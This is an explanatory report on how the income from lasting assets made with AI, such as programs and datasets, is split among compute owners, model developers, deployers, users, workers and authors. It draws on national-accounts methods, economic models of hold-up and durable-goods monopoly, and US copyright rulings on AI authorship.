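# Who profits from the lasting assets that AI systems create

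## Lasting assets, rents and the parties who can claim them

AI systems write software, draw up designs, assemble datasets and help to make inventions. Some of this work earns or saves money for years after the customer has paid for the AI. Economists have long studied who ends up with the money from lasting assets such as books, drugs and computer programs. The answer depends on intellectual property law, contracts, secrecy, competition and control of scarce inputs such as computing power. With AI, a firm can now buy a working program for little more than the price of the computation that produced it, and that price may be tiny compared with what the program later earns.

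In economics, a rent is income above the amount needed to produce an asset or service, which the recipient gets because something is scarce or protected. A drug maker collects a rent when it charges more than it needs to cover its research, its failed drugs and an ordinary return to investors. A durable asset is one that yields value for more than a year after its creation, such as a program, design, dataset or patent.

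Most of the durable assets that AI can make are non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A thousand offices can run the same program at once, for example. Whether such an asset earns anything for its holder depends on its excludability, the holder's ability to stop others from using it. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume from the US Copyright Office, explains what happens without excludability. The creator of a work pays a large initial cost that copiers avoid, and each further copy costs either of them almost nothing. Copiers therefore enter the market and push the price down towards the cost of copying, so the creator may never recover the initial cost. Copyright is one remedy, because it lets the holder charge more than a copy costs.

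Lutes warns that legal protection that supports prices beyond full cost recovery leaves too few people using the work and raises costs for the next creator who wants to build on it. Income beyond full cost recovery is a rent as defined here. So when AI makes a work cheaper to create, less of its price goes to recovering the cost, and the same protection yields a larger rent.

Lutes sorts the interested parties into the public, the suppliers of AI models, and the rightsholders, who may be the original creators or companies that have acquired their rights. The question of profit needs a finer division, because a chip maker and a model developer bargain with each other over the same revenue, and so do a firm and its staff. Six groups have a possible claim:

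- Compute owners make the chips, or own the data centres, on which AI runs.
- Model developers train AI models and sell access to them, usually by the token, a small unit of text that is often only part of a word.
- Deployers are the firms or people who use a model to make something and who hold the result.
- Users are the final customers of a product or service that AI helped to make.
- Workers do the tasks that deployers may hand over to AI, and often check what comes back.
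- Authors of training material wrote the text and code, or made the images, from which developers built their models.

### A program that costs $2,000

Much AI use creates no lasting asset. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a train timetable, for example, has no further use for the answer after catching the train. The payment and the benefit are both small, and both come on the same day.

Now take a firm that spends $2,000 on tokens to have an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, build a program. The program takes over some routine paperwork and saves the firm $30,000 a year for five years. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so the right comparison for the $2,000 is the present value of those savings. At 10% interest, with each year's saving arriving at the end of the year, the sum is

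30,000/1.1 + 30,000/1.1² + 30,000/1.1³ + 30,000/1.1⁴ + 30,000/1.1⁵ ≈ 113,700.

The first year's saving contributes about $27,300 and the fifth $18,600. The token bill is less than 2% of the total, and the firm earns it back in under a month.

The model developer charged two thousand dollars for tokens, at a rate that didn't depend on what the model wrote. Part of that revenue went to the compute owner, and both were paid before the program saved any money. The firm holds the residual claim, the right to whatever income is left after all fixed payments are made. Unless a contract provides otherwise, neither the developer nor the programmers whose published code the model learned from will get a share of the program's income over the following five years.

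This calculation overstates the firm's gain in some ways. Tokens are rarely the only cost. If employees spend $10,000 worth of their time specifying and testing the program, the total cost is $12,000, or about 11% of the present value. Some attempts also fail. A firm that abandons nine such programs for each one that works spends $20,000 on tokens per success, which is still under 18% of the present value. Savings also seldom hold steady for five years. If they shrink by a third each year after the first, their present value is about $63,600, and the token bill is about 3% of it. The gap between price and value remains after each of these corrections, though it would close quickly if they all applied at once to a program with more modest savings.

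However, non-rivalry favours large holders. If the firm has fifty offices that do the same paperwork, the $2,000 program may save it $1.5 million a year.

The firm may not keep all of the saving. It may not own the program under copyright law. Rivals may also spend $2,000 on programs of their own, and competition can then pass the saving on to customers through lower prices. In that case the gain becomes consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, and nobody collects a rent.

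### How statisticians count lasting assets

For decades, national statisticians have had to decide which intangible work counts as capital. They follow the System of National Accounts, the international standard behind gross domestic product (GDP). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, began counting software as investment in 1998 and research and development in 2013. The 2025 revision of the standard adds the data that organisations produce for their own use, according to Santiago Calderón (2026), *Toward Economics Statistics On: Own-Account Data and Databases Assets for 1997–2024*. The older rules treated a database differently depending on whether its maker meant to sell or keep it. National statistical offices have until about 2029–2030 to make the change, and BEA's figures for data are still experimental.

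Data count as an asset if their holder uses them repeatedly in production for more than a year. Santiago Calderón gives the example of payroll records, which a firm creates to pay people but may keep and reuse to design better pay packages. Warehouse inventory records mostly don't qualify because they go out of date too soon. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the new standard's chapter on digital assets, classifies AI systems as software and encourages countries to report them separately.

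Under the draft's rules, a person who lets a website collect data about them has produced nothing and supplied no service. If the site does pay for permission, the payment is recorded as rent, a category statisticians otherwise reserve for access to things nobody produced, such as land. The website's spending on collecting the data counts as investment, and the resulting asset belongs to the website.

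Most data are never sold, so statisticians value them at what they cost to make. For each occupation, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) multiplies the number of employees by their average wage and by the share of their time spent building data assets, which it puts at 90% for data entry keyers and 60% for database administrators. It then scales up the total to cover equipment and other inputs, using the ten-year average ratio of output to pay in two computing industries. BEA estimates that American organisations invested $875 billion in data for their own use in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997, and held a stock worth about $1,966 billion. Private investment in data is comparable in size to private investment in software or in research. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* found that counting data as capital raises the contribution of information technology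 capital to American growth by about a third.

These assets lose value fast. BEA assumes that data lose a third of their remaining value each year. It calculates this by dividing 1.65, the declining-balance rate it also uses for software, by an average service life of five years. An asset worth $100 when new is then worth $67 after a year, $30 after three and $13 after five. Actual service lives vary a great deal. According to the United Nations draft, behavioural data for targeted advertising tend to date quickly, while an AI program that improves through use may deserve a longer life than ordinary software. Because the assets depreciate fast, a claim on the first year or two of profits is worth much more than a claim on profits from later years.

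Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give a hypothetical example similar to the $2,000 program. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is a running cost, like electricity. The $100 is an investment and the entire addition to GDP. The AI provider accounts for $25 of it, paying $20 in wages and keeping $5 as operating surplus. The software company accounts for the other $75, paying $55 in wages and keeping $20. The three BEA economists warn against treating the $25 as the contribution of AI, because the tool has probably made the software company more productive as well. That gain is part of the company's $20 but is "not separately identifiable".

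The $2,000 program would add even less to the accounts. The firm built it for its own use, so it has no price, and BEA values such software at cost too. With $10,000 of staff time, it would enter the accounts as an asset of about $12,000. Depreciated at a third a year, it would be valued at about $1,600 after five years, by which point it would have saved the firm $150,000. Valuation at cost leaves out the part of the value that is rent. The payroll method has a further problem as agents take over more of the work, because hours that pass from staff to agents drop out of the wage total at once, while the agents' cost enters only gradually, through the ten-year average.

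Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for reforming American statistics, describes other gaps. Firms treat most of their spending on fitting AI to their own work, such as prompt libraries, internal tests and curated datasets, as a current expense, so the resulting assets go unrecorded. If a model becomes twice as useful to a firm at the same cost, its recorded value doesn't change. Prices don't capture what users gain from free and bundled AI services. Losses also go unrecorded, including any income that authors lose when AI trained on their work competes with them.

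### How much new work is AI-made

The best recent figures cover code and are self-reported by programmers. In May–July 2026, the software company JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers around the world about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. According to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), agents wrote about 47% of the code entirely, people wrote about 38% with some AI assistance, and people wrote about 27% without AI. The figures add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so each is approximate. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it weighted the sample to correct for having too many of its own customers in it.

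Developers varied widely around the average. Around 22% had agents write more than 80% of their code, and one in five wrote nothing without AI help. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers were in the group that relied most heavily on agents, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. Developers who work mainly in C and C++ wrote 38% of their code by hand.

An earlier survey by the company Sonar found that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The article also reports the higher share that Google gives for itself. Sonar's category is looser than the one behind JetBrains' 47%, so the two figures suggest a steep rise even allowing for different samples.

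Studies that examine the code itself are older. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on 80 million changes that 200,000 developers had made to projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate, apparently from this study, that AI wrote 29–30% of the Python functions of American contributors by the end of 2024. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 15–19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025. These range from projects with a handful of agent-made changes to projects where agents contributed to most changes.

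None of these figures measures the share of durable assets made by AI. JetBrains asked about code written in the previous month, some of which will run for a decade and some of which developers have already deleted. No comparable survey covers research across fields. American surveys of research spending have reported AI-related research separately since 2019, but that category covers spending on AI as a subject, so it would not include a drug candidate just because an AI system proposed it.

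Nobody yet measures directly what AI-made assets earn. The US national accounts have no line that identifies the economic impact of AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, and the OECD notes that investment in AI has no standard definition. Economists can look for the returns indirectly, in productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an analysis mostly finished in June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found only small effects on aggregate productivity, and most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Programs as profitable as the $2,000 one may therefore still be rare, or they may be fairly common among the minority of firms that use AI heavily but too small in total to move a national figure.

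BEA plans to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy during 2026. Its director, Arora (2026), says they will estimate what AI production contributes through data centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and similar activities. A BEA page that mentions an executive order of 29 September still listed the release as planned. The statistics will measure what the country spends on making AI, so a program that saves a firm $30,000 a year will appear in them only as $2,000 of someone else's sales, if it appears at all.

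## What decides where a rent settles

The firm in the earlier example paid $2,000 in tokens for a program worth about $113,700 to it. Whether it keeps the difference depends partly on how easily others can build the same program, and partly on who controls the other things the program needs.

### Imitators and the owners of complementary assets

In 1973 the British company EMI began selling the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays, in the United States. Within six years it had lost its market lead, and by the eighth it had left the business. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already provided both, and they could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on sale. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize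 for the invention in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revision of his 1986 article, uses the scanner to explain whether the inventor, the imitators or the owners of complementary assets profit from an invention. Complementary assets are whatever else is needed to earn money from the invention, such as factories, a sales force or a repair network.

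The inventor's share depends on how hard the invention is to copy. Teece calls protection "tight" when the law or secrecy keeps imitators out, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. He calls it "loose" when almost nothing keeps them out, as with the simplex algorithm, a published mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints. Tight protection is the exception, because competitors can often design around a patent at modest cost. An inventor with tight protection can take time to build or hire whatever else the product needs.

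When protection is loose, who profits depends on the kind of complementary asset the invention needs. Some assets are generic, like a factory that can make any running shoe, and an inventor can hire them anywhere. Others are specialised to the product, like the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. The owners of specialised assets can bargain for a large part of the profit, and Teece thinks they could take all of it in the rare case that they have an airtight monopoly and the invention is easy to copy. Heart pacemakers were easy to copy, so the companies with the best access to specialised marketing succeeded.

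The $2,000 program has loose protection in this sense. A rival that learns what the program does can have an agent write another, probably for about the same price. The rival can't buy the firm's customers, its offices or ten years of its records from a model developer. If the program works only with those, the firm holds the scarce asset and keeps the saving. If any office could use it, a software company with thousands of customers is better placed to profit from the idea than the firm that had it first.

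The same reasoning applies to model developers. Peterson (2026) points out in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that a developer may build a highly productive technology and still lose the profit to firms with manufacturing capacity or distribution networks. This gives developers one reason to seek royalties or shares in the businesses that use their models.

Some inventors keep leverage over their customers by supplying something the customers can't make. In Teece's account, licensors of petrochemical processes supply catalysts that licensees can't learn to make by analysing their structure, and the licensors can cut off a licensee that breaks the contract. A developer that runs its model on its own machines has similar leverage over customers whose programs call the model each time they run.

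### Ownership when contracts leave gaps

A customer could try to limit that hold by contract, but no contract covers everything that may happen. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

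They give the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't provide for one, so the decision belongs to the owner of the printing press. The extra run will probably happen whoever owns it, because both sides can gain, but a printer who owns the press can refuse and so can demand a larger share of the gain.

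Residual control is separate from the residual claim. A firm may be entitled to all the savings from its program while the developer controls the model the program depends on.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), shows how this affects investment. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine can deliver cheap, high-ash coal and charge a lot to switch to low-ash coal, because the plant can't easily buy elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who foresees it may choose a site between several mines, even though the coal will then cost more to transport.

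Buying the mine removes the threat, but the former owner becomes an employee who needs permission to try anything new, and so has less reason to look for better ways of running the mine.

A made-up example shows how hold-up could affect AI. Suppose a program will save a firm $18,000 in all, but the firm must first spend $10,000 of staff time fitting its work around it. If the program is ordinary code on the firm's own computers, the firm gains $8,000. Now suppose the developer hosts the program and the contract doesn't fix future prices. Once the firm has spent the staff time, the developer can threaten to withdraw the service. If the two sides split the $18,000 evenly, the firm gets $9,000, which is less than it spent. A firm that expects this won't start, and the $8,000 gain is lost.

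The threat is weaker if another developer's model could run the program. If switching would cost the firm $3,000 in retesting, the first developer can demand at most $3,000 above the ordinary price. The firm would then go ahead, because it would expect to gain at least $5,000.

Hart's later work with John Moore extended the theory to many assets and many people. It found that assets that are much more useful together should have a single owner, which suggests that a firm should own both the program and the records it processes. However, ownership protects the firm only if someone besides the developer can maintain the program. Hart notes that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were irreplaceable, since the manager could demand a huge pay rise for changing the coal. A firm is in much the same position if only one company's model can repair its code.

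### A seller who competes with past sales

If the customer owns the program and can maintain it, the developer may not be able to repeat the sale. Coase (1972) raised this problem for sellers of durable goods in *Durability and Monopoly*, using the example of one person who owned all the land in the United States.

In a smaller version of the argument, ten buyers each want one plot of land. Five would pay up to $100,000 and five up to $40,000, and the land costs the seller nothing. The best single price is $100,000, which brings in $500,000. After those sales, though, the seller can earn another $200,000 by cutting the price to $40,000 for the other five. The five high-value buyers expect this cut. If it is only a week away, they would rather wait, so the seller can charge hardly anyone more than $40,000 and collects about $400,000 in all. In Coase's version, some buyers value the land at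 barely more than it costs to supply. The price then falls almost at once to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, and the monopolist makes no profit.

Renting removes the seller's temptation to cut prices later, because a landlord who lowers next year's rent to attract poorer tenants also lowers it for richer ones. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a monopolist earns less by selling a durable good than by renting it out.

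Coase's argument applies only partly to a model developer. Customers use up tokens at once, but the program those tokens produce is durable, and each program delivered leaves one fewer job to sell tokens for. However, waiting for a lower price costs the customer money. A firm that puts off the program for a month loses $2,500 in savings, more than the entire $2,000 token bill, so it wouldn't wait even if it knew that tokens would be free next month. At a price of $40,000, it would wait a month only if it expected a price cut of more than 6%. Customers also keep thinking of new programs, whereas the demand for land in Coase's example runs out.

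*Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) shows that even a tiny cost of building capacity undoes Coase's result. A seller who wanted to supply everyone at once would have to pay for a very large facility and then have almost no use for it. Buyers know the seller won't build one, so they expect prices to fall slowly, and many buy early. In the model, the seller keeps at least 29.8% of what it would earn if it could commit to the monopoly price. AI developers have limited computing capacity and pay a great deal to add to it, so this condition probably fits them well.

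*The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn 1986) finds a similar effect in an earlier model, where a monopolist whose marginal cost rises with the rate of production reaches the efficient total only gradually. *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* (Karp 1995) finds that when the good depreciates, monopoly profit survives in some outcomes, while Coase's prediction holds in another. Programs also need replacing as the work around them changes, which brings customers back.

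Past sales limit what a developer can charge for improvements. Suppose a newer model could write a version that saves $33,000 a year instead of $30,000. A customer who already has the old version will pay at most the present value of the extra $3,000 a year, about $11,400 over five years. A customer with neither version would gain about $125,100. Sold software may also compete with its original seller more strongly than sold land does, because a customer who is free to sell copies of a program can do so and still keep it.

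A developer can avoid much of this by renting, which means hosting the program or selling an agent that does the work continuously. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to do this, but warn that an agent that has absorbed a company's unwritten knowledge could become "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". That would bring back the hold-up problem on a larger scale.

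### The $2,000 program in four markets

The sums in this part leave out staff time and assume that supplying the tokens costs the developer $2,000, including an ordinary return.

Suppose several developers sell models that would do the job equally well. If one charges $3,000, another can win the order at $2,900, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is near $2,000. The deployer then keeps about $111,700, or 98% of the program's value. Narayanan and Kapur argue that token sales fit this pattern unusually well. At least three companies have kept models of similar quality at the frontier, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests and switch between them easily. Cheaper models are only slightly less capable.

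But prices don't yet look like those of a pure commodity. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models that scored the same on intelligence tests, yet buyers kept using both. Some buyers must value qualities that the tests miss. The bill may also be too small to matter. A firm that could have the program for $200 instead of $2,000 would save 1.6% of the program's value, and might not think that worth the risk of using a less familiar model.

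The second market has one developer and no close rival. The most the developer can charge depends on the firm's next best option. If a human programmer would write the same program for $40,000, the developer can charge just under $40,000, or about 35% of the value. The firm then keeps about $73,700, the same as if it had hired the programmer, so AI has added almost nothing to its profit. If the programmer would take four months longer than the model, hiring the programmer would also lose the firm about $10,000 in savings, and the developer could charge up to about $50,000.

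Smaller jobs leave the deployer less. If a program is worth only $30,000, a firm won't pay a programmer $40,000 to write it. Its alternative is to do without, so a sole developer could in principle charge the full $30,000. In practice, the developer would need to know what each program was worth to each customer. If it has a single token rate and sets it at 20 times the ordinary rate, a large customer whose program is worth at least $40,000 pays $40,000, and the firm with the $30,000 program buys nothing. For every large customer, there may be ten whose programs are worth only $10,000 each. If each program costs the developer $2,000 to produce, a bill of $10,000 would earn it $88,000 above cost from all eleven customers, compared with $38,000 from charging the large one $40,000. A sole developer with many small customers will therefore often charge much less than the ceiling.

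In the third market, the firm's competitors can build the same program. Once they have, each can cut prices to win business, and they will keep cutting until customers have nearly all of the saving. Each firm still has to recover its $2,000, or about $530 a year over five years, so its customers end up paying about $29,500 a year less in total. A firm that builds the program a year before its rivals keeps about $27,300 of savings, less its token bill. After that the program earns it nothing extra, but the firm still needs it because its lower prices depend on the saving.

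If there is also only one developer, the firms would still pay up to $40,000 each, because a firm without the program would lose money at the new prices. The developer then collects the rent, customers get the rest of the saving, and the firms make only an ordinary return.

The fourth market is short of computing capacity. Suppose computing usually accounts for $1,000 of the $2,000 token bill, and the shortage raises its market price to $9,000 and the bill to $10,000. The firm still wants the program, so someone gains $8,000. Who gains depends on contracts signed before the shortage.

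| How the developer gets its computing | What the deployer pays for tokens | Who gains the $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Long lease at the old price | Current price | Developer |
| Rented at current prices | Current price | Compute owner |
| Long lease at the old price | Price fixed by contract | Deployer |
| Rented at current prices | Price fixed by contract | Compute owner, at the developer's expense |

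Teece makes the general point that an inventor who expects an invention to raise demand for a scarce input can buy up capacity before announcing it and gain when the price rises. The shortage price is limited, though, because capacity goes to the highest bidders, who all pay roughly what the last successful bidder is willing to pay. If that is $10,000, the firm with $113,700 at stake pays $10,000 and keeps the rest.

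A company with a long lease on capacity loses money if capacity becomes plentiful. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, a model developer, has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade. About 80% of that cannot be cancelled or must be paid however little the company uses. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so the company gains in a shortage and bears much of the loss in a glut. Narayanan and Kapur expect the scarcity of tokens to be temporary. They cite the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when network capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared.

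### One provider and two rival customers

Developers usually sell to firms that compete with one another, so what one firm buys changes what its rival wants to buy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models this with one developer and two rival firms. Each firm pays the developer to fine-tune its AI model, or train it further, on the firm's own data, and sells a product built on the result. The two firms represent companies such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which have both fine-tuned OpenAI's models to make assistants for lawyers.

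Each firm chooses V, the amount of data it uses for fine-tuning. The quality of its product is the base quality of the model plus V. The other relationships are:

- Demand for a firm's product = 1 − its price − θp × (its price − its rival's price) + its quality + θq × (its quality − its rival's quality).
- A firm's profit = (its price − the inference price) × demand − the fine-tuning price × V − cV × V².
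- The provider's profit from each firm = the inference price × demand + the fine-tuning price × V − cF × V².

Inference here means running the finished model to answer customers' questions. The numbers θp and θq measure how readily customers switch to the firm with the lower price or the better product, respectively. The cost of cleaning data for training depends on cV, and the provider's computing cost for fine-tuning depends on cF. Both costs grow with the square of the amount of data, V, so doubling V quadruples them.

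The provider first announces its two prices. The firms then choose their amounts of data at the same time. They see the quality of each other's products before setting their own prices, and customers buy last. Qian and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the firms' prices, because each player chooses with the later moves in mind.

When computing gets cheaper (cF falls), the provider's profit and consumer surplus always rise. The two firms' profits rise if computing was already cheap but fall if it was expensive. The provider responds to its lower costs by cutting the fine-tuning price, so both firms buy more fine-tuning. Both improve, so neither gains an advantage over the other, but both pay more to clean data. Better products also attract more use, and the provider may then raise the inference price. If computing was expensive, the firms were buying little fine-tuning, so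 the price cut saves them less than these added costs.

For example, if θp, θq and cV all equal 1 and the base quality is zero, the equations imply that a fall in cF from 8 to 3 raises the provider's profit by about 7% and consumer surplus by about 15%, but lowers each firm's profit by about 2%. Each firm's profit starts to rise once cF falls below about 2.7. A further fall from 3 to 0.5 raises each firm's profit by about 10% and the provider's by about 17%.

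The firms' loss comes mainly from their rivalry in quality, and it nearly disappears in this example when θq is zero. The same fall in cF would still cut the firms' profits by about 2% if competing providers, rather than a single one, sold both services at marginal cost. But each firm would earn about four times as much as it does with a single provider, so competition among providers affects the firms' profits far more than the price of computing does.

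Other assumptions limit what the model can show about programs written by agents. The provider pays for computing only when it fine-tunes, not when it answers questions, whereas the $2,000 example involved no fine-tuning and the firm paid only for inference. The game is also played once, so quality bought now gives no advantage later, and nobody in the model owns a durable asset.

Qian and colleagues also vary how strongly the firms compete. Stronger competition on quality always raises the provider's profit and lowers the firms' profits, but stronger competition on price can raise the firms' profits because the provider may respond by charging them less.

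### Access fees and usage fees

A seller of AI can charge a fixed fee for access, a fee for each unit of use, or both. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) analyzes the effects of each fee when the seller is a foreign monopolist. In its model, many firms in one sector sell slightly different products and can replace their unskilled workers with AI. The displaced workers move to the country's other sector, where wages fall as more of them arrive.

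A usage fee adds to the cost of each unit, and firms pass it on with a markup. An access fee adds to a firm's fixed costs. New firms enter until profits just cover fixed costs, so an access fee leaves room for fewer firms and fewer products. With national income unchanged, an access fee equal to a quarter of a firm's other fixed costs would reduce the number of firms by 20%. The access fee therefore reduces output, unlike in the standard theory of such pricing, where the number of customers is fixed and a monopolist charges little for use and takes its profit through the access fee without reducing output.

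The most that the monopolist can charge depends on what a firm would do without AI. Athey and Scott Morton call the limit the adoption frontier:

highest usage fee = cost per unit without AI × (F / (F + access fee))^(1/(σ−1)) − cost per unit of the skilled labour still needed with AI

F is the firm's other fixed cost, and σ measures how easily customers switch between products. Suppose a unit costs $10 to make without AI and needs $2 of skilled labour with it. With no access fee, the usage fee can be as high as $8. If σ is 5 and the access fee is a quarter of F, the limit drops to about $7.46. A monopolist typically uses both fees and sets them on the frontier, so if a regulator caps one, the other will rise.

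When rival firms have adopted AI, displaced workers' wages fall, so a firm without AI can hire them for less. If that reduces the cost per unit without AI from $10 to $7, the highest usage fee falls from $8 to $5. The human programmer's $40,000 could fall too. If AI takes so much of programmers' work that one of them will write the program for $25,000, a sole developer can charge only about 22% of the program's value instead of 35%. The deployer keeps the difference, which in effect comes out of programmers' pay.

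Workers in this model can also lose through both lower wages and higher prices. Their wages fall when cheap AI arrives. If the monopolist then raises its fees, prices rise, but firms don't go back to hiring unskilled workers, because each firm either adopts AI completely or not at all.

These national losses depend heavily on the assumption that AI is imported and the fees leave the economy. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that this assumption may also roughly describe countries where the profits of domestic AI firms don't circulate widely. Where they do circulate, part of the fee returns as wages, taxes and dividends, so the national loss is smaller. Competition among providers would reduce both fees in any country.

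An access fee also takes a larger share of a small deployer's savings. Suppose a developer charges $20,000 a year for access to the model that runs the paperwork program. A firm with fifty offices pays $400 an office and saves $30,000 in each. A firm with one office pays two-thirds of its savings in fees.

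## Copyright and patents in work made by AI

Once rivals can build the same program, competition passes the saving on to customers, and the firm that had it first benefits only from its head start. Copyright and patents can lengthen that head start because each lets its holder legally stop others from using something they could otherwise use freely, but the two rights cover different things.

Copyright covers the particular words, images or lines of code that an author has put into lasting form, but not ideas, procedures or methods of operation. A rival that copies the paperwork program's code infringes its copyright, but one that finds out what the program does and writes new code for the same job doesn't. A patent covers the invention itself, so its holder can stop even someone who later invents the same thing independently. To get a patent, the inventor must publish how the invention works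 and persuade the patent office that it is useful, new and not obvious.

American copyright begins as soon as the author creates the work and lasts until 70 years after the author's death. If an employer owns the copyright, it lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner. American authors must register a work before they can sue for infringement. Most American patents last 20 years from the date of application, and patents on ornamental designs last 15 years from the grant.

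Few programs stay useful for nearly that long. If the savings from a program shrink by a third each year, about 92% of their present value arrives in the first five years. For such assets, whether the right exists matters much more than when it expires.

### Why American law requires a human author

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, a district court upheld the refusal, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed that ruling in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026).

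The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so the appeal judges looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. An author owns property, has a lifespan used to measure the copyright's term, leaves heirs, signs transfers and forms intentions. Machines appear in the Act only as tools. The judges didn't treat any one of these traits as essential. Nineteenth-century courts, for example, recognised married women as authors even though they could not own copyrights. But the judges concluded that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. The Copyright Office had also adopted the human-author rule in 1973, and the judges inferred that Congress accepted it when it passed the Act three years later.

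Thaler pointed out that companies can legally be authors. The judges replied that an employer is only "considered the author" under the Act. A person creates the work, and the law immediately passes that person's rights to the employer.

The ruling left open whether Thaler himself could be the author. He had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously, and argued only later that he was the author because he had built and used it, so the D.C. Circuit didn't consider that argument. The court did say that a person who creates, operates or uses AI can be the author of a work made with it. Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, therefore predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect. That depends on how much a person must do to count as the author.

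### How much a person must contribute

After receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) that prompts alone don't make someone the author of an output, given the technology then generally available. It reasoned that a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't cover, and that the AI system determines how to express them.

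The Office tested this by asking Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with highly detailed wood. The picture had the cat and the pipe but no detailed wooden setting. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, colour or pose, so the system supplied them, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

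Older cases about commissioned work support the Office's view. In one, a company that had ordered a computer program claimed to be its author. The appeals court rejected the claim, comparing supplying the idea for a program to supplying the disk it is stored on.

Some commenters said a user who revises a prompt hundreds of times is like a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas looks right. Others pointed out that Jackson Pollock didn't control exactly where his paint landed. The U.S. Copyright Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and physically carried out those choices himself. It compared revising a prompt to rolling dice again, since the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The work of revising doesn't qualify the output for copyright either, because American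 law requires originality, not effort.

The Office accepted that its conclusion could change if new tools gave users enough control, but thought more automation might strengthen it. Coding agents that plan and write a whole feature from a short instruction probably add automation rather than control. A programmer who directs an agent function by function and rewrites parts of its code has a better claim to copyright.

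People can still hold copyright in what they add to AI output. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn mask surrounded by roses and asked for a photorealistic version. The US Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it. It refused another applicant who had an AI system redraw a photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the applicant had too little control over the result. In the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, copyright covered the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. Creative edits to AI output also qualify, but the copyright covers only the edits. Choosing and arranging two or three items is generally too little to qualify.

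Applicants to the U.S. Copyright Office have to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that contained some.

A court may soon test the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at a state fair in Colorado. The Office refused to register it because Allen would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney generated, and he sued in September 2024. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compares his use of AI to photography, while the Office accuses him of claiming expression that Midjourney created. The comparison matters because the Supreme Court ruled in 1884 that a photographer can be an author by choosing the pose, costume and arrangement of a picture. The Office replies that an AI user is more like a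 client who gives an artist general directions.

Allen asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025. The U.S. Copyright Office asked for the same in January 2026 in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Congressional Research Service mentioned both requests on 17 November 2026 and reported no decision. The court doesn't have to accept the Office's reading of the Copyright Act. If Allen wins and other courts agree, firms could own much more of the code their staff generate by prompting AI.

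### Who owns a program that is 90% AI-written

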